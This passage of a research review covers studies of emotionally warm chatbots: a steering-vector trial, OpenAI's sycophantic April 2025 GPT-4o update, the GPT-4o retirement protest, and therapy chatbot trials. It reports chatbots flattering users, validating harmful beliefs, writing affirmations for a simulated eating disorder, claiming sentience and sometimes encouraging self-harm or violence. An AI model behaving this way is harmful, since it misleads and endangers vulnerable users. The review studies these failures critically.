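The obvious way to make a chatbot friendlier is to instruct it, but users can override the instruction by asking for a different style. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes on long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

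$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the steering vector, $h'$ is the result, and $\lambda$ is the dose, a number that multiplies $v$. If $h$ had only two numbers, (2, 5), and $v$ were (0.4, −1), a dose of 0.5 would give (2.2, 4.5) and a dose of −0.5 would give (1.8, 5.5). At a dose of zero, the model behaves as usual.

To find the right vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. A training program then searched for the $v$ that maximises the average of

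$$\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,(\Delta_S - \Delta_A)\big)$$

$\Delta_S$ is the amount by which adding $dv$ to the activations raises the log probability of the relationship-seeking reply, and $\Delta_A$ is the same for the avoiding reply. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The program sets $d$ at random to +1, which adds the vector, or −1, which subtracts it. The score improves if adding the vector makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it makes the avoiding reply more likely, so the same vector can be used to push the model in either direction.

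Kirk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at layer 31. They simulated users who asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to "act more like a tool" or to talk like a close friend. The steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that had only been instructed moved by about four points.

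A separate group of 297 people found the replies more relationship-seeking at higher doses and still coherent. The model's scores on most standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of normal between −1 and +1, but sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% over the wider range from −1.5 to +1.5, much as it did when Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warm. The friendlier versions in the trial were therefore probably also more flattering, and the results cannot show how much of their effect came from flattery.

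### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The main trial began with 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the month.

The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people on each. It also randomly assigned whether they discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or UK policy debates, and whether the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations or started afresh each day. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday and earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks.

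In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They were also randomly assigned a dose, subject and memory condition, but which of the two trials they joined was not random.

The main results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones, averaged over the month for anything measured repeatedly. All the scales run from 0 to 100:

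| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

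The people on negative doses had a chatbot that was colder than the unmodified Llama, so these differences do not show how a friendly chatbot compares with an ordinary one.

### Liking and wanting

The gap in engagement narrowed during the month, which the averages don't show. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by slightly more. That rise accounted for at least half of the narrowing. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the versions at the start or the end.

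To interpret this, Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he stopped enjoying years ago. The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by a weekly statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

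Agreement with that statement rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster at higher doses, while the appeal of the friendly versions fell. The feeling of being understood also fell, by 1.7 points a week, and faster at higher doses. People grew sadder about losing a companion that they enjoyed less and felt less understood by, which Kirk and colleagues see as an early sign of dependence. Declining excitement alone would not be concerning, since novelty also wears off in good marriages while attachment deepens.

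They then looked for the pattern in individuals. They fitted a line to each person's liking and another to the person's wanting, and sorted people by whether the lines rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit the dependence profile. The researchers estimated that one more person would fit the profile for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Combined with their other figures, this implies a rise from about 21% to 25%. The share was about 18% among people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot and about 27% among people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking one.

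### More is not always better

Of the five versions, the moderate one at +0.5 was the most engaging, produced the most attachment and did most to make people want AI companionship in future. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes or recalls its childhood may claim more than people will accept from a machine. Because the trial tested only five doses, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1.

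Giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on how much participants liked it or on their health, and made them only slightly more likely to see it as a friend. These effects are smaller than one might expect from *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, an earlier essay in which Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argued that people may come to perceive deeper relationships with AI as it becomes more personalised. Participants did notice when the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without one. One possible reason for the small effects is that friendliness creates an impression of memory. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised.

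Personal conversations followed the same pattern as friendliness. They were more engaging than political ones at first, but that advantage disappeared while reliance on the AI grew. Some of that reliance may come from the questions, which asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. People who spent a month discussing politics would have less reason to say yes.

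### Saying goodbye

People's reports of attachment may not match their behavior. At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% chose to do it. They had reported more sadness at parting (66 out of 100) than those who left (36).

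Some of this is politeness, since people also say "please" to chatbots. But people who had talked to the chatbot only once had half the odds of saying goodbye as those who had used it for a month, or a rate of about 28%. Politeness alone would not explain the higher rate after a month, although the people who signed up for a month may have differed from the others to begin with.

The test gives weaker support to the idea that friendliness causes attachment. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate dose, but they were also common at the coldest dose (−1), so the positive and negative doses did not differ significantly overall. At −1, 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses. Perhaps they had hoped for some warmth and did not get it.

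### Better moods but no better health

Attachment to a chatbot is not a problem if the chatbot does people good. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined them into separate scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average harm or benefit.

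People felt better right after talking to a friendly chatbot, by 2.5 points more than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

Participants who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations don't seem to have harmed them, since they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the political group was better off than those people by 0.09. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the difference as a possible opportunity cost, meaning that participants might have spent the time on something more useful. Participants were not randomly assigned to one session or twenty, so the comparison with the one-session group is less reliable than the comparison between topics. The chatbot was also a general assistant, and a system designed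 for therapy might do better.

### Beliefs about machine consciousness

Friendly chatbots also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month, participants with a friendly chatbot rated AI assistants as *seeming* 11 points more conscious than participants with a cold one did. On a measure that combined questions about consciousness, emotions, self-awareness, pain and pleasure, they also moved 4.9 points towards believing that AI really is conscious, though most participants still believed that it isn't.

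Kirk and colleagues found no such change in belief among people who had a single session, and conclude that the change takes repeated conversations. But they surveyed the repeated-conversation group on its last day and the single-session group a month after its only conversation. A single chat might change beliefs briefly, and they would have missed it. They could also have missed a brief change in the intention to seek AI companionship, which was unchanged a month after a single session.

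### Is this dependence?

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) described the findings as addiction-like patterns. The evidence for that is weak, and Kirk and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that a larger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the largest dose in their trial put people off.

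Psychologists also set stricter standards for these terms. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In attachment theory, people are attached to someone if they want to stay close to that person, turn to that person in distress, gain the confidence to explore from the relationship, and suffer when the two are apart. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite harm. The reviewers concluded that none of the studies had shown true attachment or a distinct addiction.

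The trial could not have shown loss of control, because the researchers decided when people talked to the chatbot and for how long. Participants had no chance to binge on it or to try to cut down and fail. "Wanting" here refers to the feelings people reported.

Sadness may also have risen because the conversations were ending for good. Most of the rise came in the final week. The statement was the same each week, but in earlier weeks the conversations were stopping only for the weekend. That would explain why sadness rose at every dose, including the cold ones. Friendliness added 0.6 points a week to the rise for each unit of $\lambda$, or about 2 points between the first week and the last, and this effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Most of the 6-point difference in sadness must therefore have been there from early on.

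This also affects the sorting of individuals, which used only the direction of each line, however slight the slope. If the final week raised most people's sadness, any of them whose enjoyment fell slightly would be placed in the dependence group. The objection doesn't apply to the difference between friendly and cold chatbots, since everyone went through the final week, but the 23% is not a reliable measure of the share of people becoming dependent.

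Another trial provides some evidence against addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

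On the other hand, the setting may have understated the effects of friendliness in ordinary life. Each participant had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, for a total of less than three and a half hours. Participants were drawn from the general population, not from people who had sought out a companion because they were lonely, and they chose from a list of 25 topics. The model was also far weaker than the chatbots of late 2026. A better one might hold people's interest for longer or understand them well enough to benefit them somewhat.

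Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement, in which AI takes up time that people would have spent on healthier activities, may describe the risk better than addiction. Their trial was poorly suited to detecting it, because ten minutes a day displaces very little. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and met more people in person. Most of them used AI mainly for work, so an assistant may displace human contact even if it doesn't seek a relationship. For example, a person who can't ask ChatGPT may ask a colleague.

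Longer-term evidence is weaker in other ways. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the many users who dropped out, but users were not randomly assigned to a chatbot, and people whose social lives were already shrinking may have been the ones who turned to chatbots. About a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using chatbots altogether, so evidently many people can give them up.

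### First impressions as a training signal

Released models have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model behaved like their Llama at a dose ($\lambda$) of 0.28, a little over half the dose of 0.5 that had the strongest effects. In an earlier test, raising $\lambda$ by 1 added about 2.4 points to a similar score, so if scores kept rising at the same yearly rate, typical models would reach 0.5 during 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the scores come from one AI model judging single replies to prompts written to elicit the behaviour.

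The trend could have arisen without developers intending it. They commonly train chatbots on which replies people prefer in short, isolated exchanges, when friendliness is most appealing. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would have seen an 11-point advantage for the relationship-seeking versions, nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month.

Collecting the ratings later would reduce this bias but not reverse it, because the friendly versions were still rated higher after twenty conversations. Even a measure taken over months, like the one Microsoft used for XiaoIce, could favour a chatbot that people are sad to leave. In the trial, a developer who chose the version with the highest ratings, attachment or demand for more would have picked +0.5 each time, although the results for helpfulness and health gave no reason to prefer it.

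## ChatGPT and emotional attachment

Many participants in the British trial had already used AI for companionship or emotional support, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, but when it removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model for more than a year, some users mourned the model as a friend and campaigned for its return. A few months earlier, an update had made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

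### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

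OpenAI trains its chat models first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

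OpenAI did not give the weights of these signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the honest reply leads by

$$0.1 - 0.4w$$

so flattery wins once $w$ is above a quarter. Two changes that each shifted 15% of the weight to users' ratings would be harmless separately, but together they would make the model flatter people.

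OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had been trained to improve. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results and user ratings over these reports and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

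By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Considering long-term satisfaction may only partly help, since people in the British trial still preferred the friendlier chatbots after twenty conversations.

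### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people prefer a flattering chatbot even when it gives them worse advice. The study tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models said, on average, that 51% of them were not at fault.

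The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, in eight rounds of messages. Half used a sycophantic version and half used a version that did not simply endorse what they had done. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic group was 1.04 points more convinced of being in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the replies 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason its users were less willing to repair the relationship.

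Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from the other version talking people out of their opinions. The experiment also measured intentions straight after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. But the higher ratings for the sycophantic version are direct evidence of the problem OpenAI had in April, when it trained a model partly on users' approval.

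### ChatGPT's heaviest users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT shortly before the April update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used software to analyse more than three million conversations without any person reading them. The software looked for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and the chatbot's use of pet names. The study compared randomly selected users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the thousand heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

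Power users' conversations showed every sign more often, and pet names more than twice as often. Still, most of the roughly 6,000 power users rarely or never showed most of the signs. The signs were concentrated in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most of the users the researchers could follow over time showed no increase, but a small minority showed more signs as the weeks passed.

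In a voluntary survey with 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. They were also slightly more likely to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them. The study covered only conversations in English.

These data can't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment, because lonely people may use it more. Comparing voice and text in these data is also misleading. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when the researchers later randomly assigned people to voice or text, those who typed had more emotional conversations. The earlier gap probably reflects what people choose each mode for, since much of their typing is for work.

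### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: personal (such as what they were grateful for), non-personal (such as how history shaped technology) or any topic they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

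The table gives the main estimates, with daily use held constant in the first three rows. Loneliness runs from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5:

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with any topic | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
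| Longer daily use | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

All the effects were small, and average dependence was already low after the first week, at 1.45. An expressive voice did not make people more dependent than text did.

Even the randomised comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the researchers compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, and the version affected how much time people spent. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so someone who spent five minutes a day was keener than the average text user but less keen than the average engaging voice user. If keener people are more prone to dependence, comparing people with equal usage makes text look worse than it is.

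Heavy use was correlated with dependence, but this doesn't establish that it caused dependence, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Those who talked longest ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than the others, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Chatting may have caused these differences, or trouble during the month may have led people to chat more. The engaging voice made people talk longer, but some of that may be because speaking takes longer than reading.

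On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused these changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. If those who found the chatbot unhelpful or upsetting were more likely to leave, the results overrepresent the people it suited.

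### People who came to harm

It is hard to learn about rare cases from averages over a thousand people, but ChatGPT has so many users that even rare cases involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

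The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and on detection software, which can easily produce false alarms when the signs it looks for are rare. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for users' messages about violent thoughts. It flagged 133 messages, but two of the researchers read them and agreed with only 82 of the flags.

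Moore and colleagues studied what happens when chatbot conversations go badly wrong, analysing 391,562 messages from 19 people selected because chatbots had harmed them. Some had answered a survey seeking such people, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for them, and journalists who had investigated cases referred a few. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions, so the study shows what delusional spirals look like but not how common they are.

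Many users believed that they had made a scientific breakthrough or that the chatbot was conscious, and the chatbot often agreed. In 37.5% of its messages, it told users that they or their ideas had great significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. This may be because romance keeps people talking, or because people who want romance already intend to have a long chat.

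Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to their chart, or more than 80% according to their introduction. Both figures include replies that merely summarise what the user said, which good listeners also do.

The chatbot's responses to crises are harder to excuse. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two different figures, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after users expressed violent thoughts. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

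About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. It was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, so most people would have been using it, and the high share does not show that it is more dangerous than other models. Delusions and sycophancy also appear in chats with its successor, GPT-5, but there are too few of those chats to compare the two models.

### Removing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that staff had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company restored the model only for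 paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts wrote that week. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, including 6% that did both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another grieved for a friend called Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

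Lai argues that the lack of choice turned private grief into a protest about rights. About half (16) of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also mentioned rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. This is suggestive, but people who write "forced" may already think in terms of rights.

The campaign continued after GPT-4o returned. In September, OpenAI began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This was a safety measure, but it meant that users attached to GPT-4o might have their companion replaced just when the conversation became personal. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

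OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand if it counts free users, who could not choose the model. Even so, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be half a million people. Software developers could still use some versions, but four days after the retirement OpenAI withdrew the one closest to what ChatGPT users had known.

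Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. A post could have two reasons. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. Because the posts came from the campaign's supporters, they cannot show how users in general felt.

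Users' attachment constrained OpenAI temporarily. It kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and changed its successors. OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and settings for warmth. Posting peaked around the February retirement, but OpenAI went ahead anyway. The outcomes may have differed because the August removal surprised everyone at once, including people who needed the model for work, whereas by February most had moved on.

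Such attachment would be a greater problem if a company had to withdraw a popular but dangerous model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Users would defend the model because they liked it, even if it had not planned this or asked for help. OpenAI easily withdrew the flattering version of April 2025, probably in part because it had existed for only a few days.

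### Whether the newer models are colder

OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the version released in August. OpenAI wrote the tests and decided what counted as good behaviour.

Many campaigners described the same change as a loss of empathy. Keeman and Keeman, who work for a company whose software assesses chatbots' psychological safety, tested that complaint. They ran 14 scripted conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest of OpenAI's fifth-generation models. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The averages for the oldest and newest models were:

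| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was better at noticing danger, most clearly in a scenario about a child who self-harms. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, notably to someone having panic attacks.

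Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their test is too weak to support this. They instructed every model to "be warm", which could hide a difference in how warm the models are by default. They also did not test the larger GPT-5 models that many subscribers had to switch to. A user who misses Hugh may be missing his jokes and turns of phrase, which a clinical score for empathy does not measure.

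### The case for warmth

Many users say that their attachment does them good. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) includes an interview with Vera, a 44-year-old American who first asked chatbots to work out the calories in her dogs' food and ended up in love with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she says. She has an autoimmune disorder, her husband works long hours, and her friends and family live abroad. She says her alternatives are talking to herself or to the dogs. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska told Tait that insulting people for using an AI companion could do more psychological damage than the companion itself.

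Such accounts cannot show how Vera would have fared without Claude. She might have made a friend by now or had nobody. But they do show that making a chatbot colder hurts people who may have little else.

A colder chatbot may not be safer. In the four-week trial, the neutral voice was the more distant of the two voices and more often failed to offer support. Among people who talked longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more compulsive use than those with text. However, Fang and colleagues link emotionally distant chatbots to less loneliness and more socialising at average or low daily use. The evidence on emotional distance is mixed, and weak in both directions because participants chose how long to talk.

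OpenAI now lets users set ChatGPT's warmth themselves. This responds to the campaigners' demand for choice and spares people who find a friendly chatbot irritating. But the people most attached to ChatGPT can also make it warmer, and in experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, models trained to be warmer were more likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs.

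## Therapy chatbots

Developers design therapy chatbots to change how users feel, and people use them because they want that change. People also confide in ChatGPT, but it was not designed as a treatment. Researchers have tested several therapy chatbots in randomised trials, much as they would a drug.

### The Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College in the US has been developing the therapy chatbot Therabot since 2019. It uses a language model to write its own replies, while earlier therapy chatbots mostly followed scripts. In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the first clinical trial of such a system, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

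CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks. They could use it for another four weeks, but it no longer prompted them.

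The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The average scores changed as follows, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial:

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

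For an individual patient, a fall of five points or more is clinically meaningful. Dartmouth announced a 51% fall in depressive symptoms and a 31% fall in anxiety, but those figures describe the Therabot group alone. People on the waiting list also became less depressed, by about half as much. Many people sign up for a trial when they feel at their worst, and some of them would have recovered anyway. The best estimate of Therabot's effect is therefore the 3.7-point difference between the groups.

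For anxiety, the difference between the groups was 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.79 after eight, which researchers usually consider large. Concerns about weight also fell more in the Therabot group. Users spent an average of six hours with the chatbot, and only seven of the 210 participants dropped out.

### How a therapy chatbot is built

Therabot is based on a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed. The team trained its language model on dialogues curated by mental health experts. Developing it took more than 100,000 hours of human work. In earlier tests, over 90% of its replies followed good therapeutic practice.

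When good therapy is uncomfortable, a therapy chatbot responds differently from a model trained with RLVER, which rewarded the model for raising a simulated user's mood. Suppose a student writes that she will fail her exam and everyone will think she is stupid. A model rewarded for improving her mood in the next few minutes would probably reassure her. A CBT chatbot might ask what happened the last time she expected to fail, then suggest that she try a question she has been avoiding, which may make her feel worse that evening but better a month later.

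For this reason, trials measure symptoms over weeks instead of minutes of use or mood after each reply. But symptom questionnaires would make a poor training reward, because they give only a few scores per patient and don't show which replies helped. The Therabot trial used them to evaluate the finished system.

Therabot also looks for signs of crisis. If a user mentions suicide, it shows a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line. During the trial, trained staff checked all of its replies, but only after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and contacted users 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

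Heinz told Dartmouth of Therabot, "Patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. Such replies were rare, but if each went to a different person, one user in eight received one.

### A chatbot against group therapy

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that compared Kai, a commercial chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage, with human therapists as well as a waiting list. Kai combines free conversation with exercises from CBT, mindfulness and other therapies. Like XiaoIce, it builds a profile of each user and adapts to it. Software flags messages that suggest acute distress, and licensed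 clinicians review those conversations and can contact the user.

The 977 participants were distressed Israeli university students. For 12 weeks, they had either Kai, a weekly 90-minute group session led by a psychologist, or a place on a waiting list. Their average anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21, were:

| | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
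| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

More than half of Kai's advantage at 12 weeks arose because the other students became more anxious. Kai may have protected its users from whatever was making the others worse, and Shoshani and colleagues point out that Israelis live with chronic exposure to conflict. But group therapy did no better than the waiting list at reducing anxiety, so Kai's lead over it is weak evidence that a chatbot can match an effective human therapist. The groups had about 20 members, which left little time for each person. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's advantage over it on that measure was not statistically significant.

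Kai also had the advantage of being available at any hour. Its users spent an average of 82 minutes a week on it, about as long as a group session, but they could spread that time across the moments when they felt anxious.

The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to HCPLive. An assistant with no ties to the company ran the randomisation, and the analysts did not know which group was which. These precautions help, but the students knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. More than a third did not complete the final survey. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes a very similar study of Kai with 995 students, published in April 2026. It appears to be the same trial, so it should not count as a second success.

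### What the trials show together

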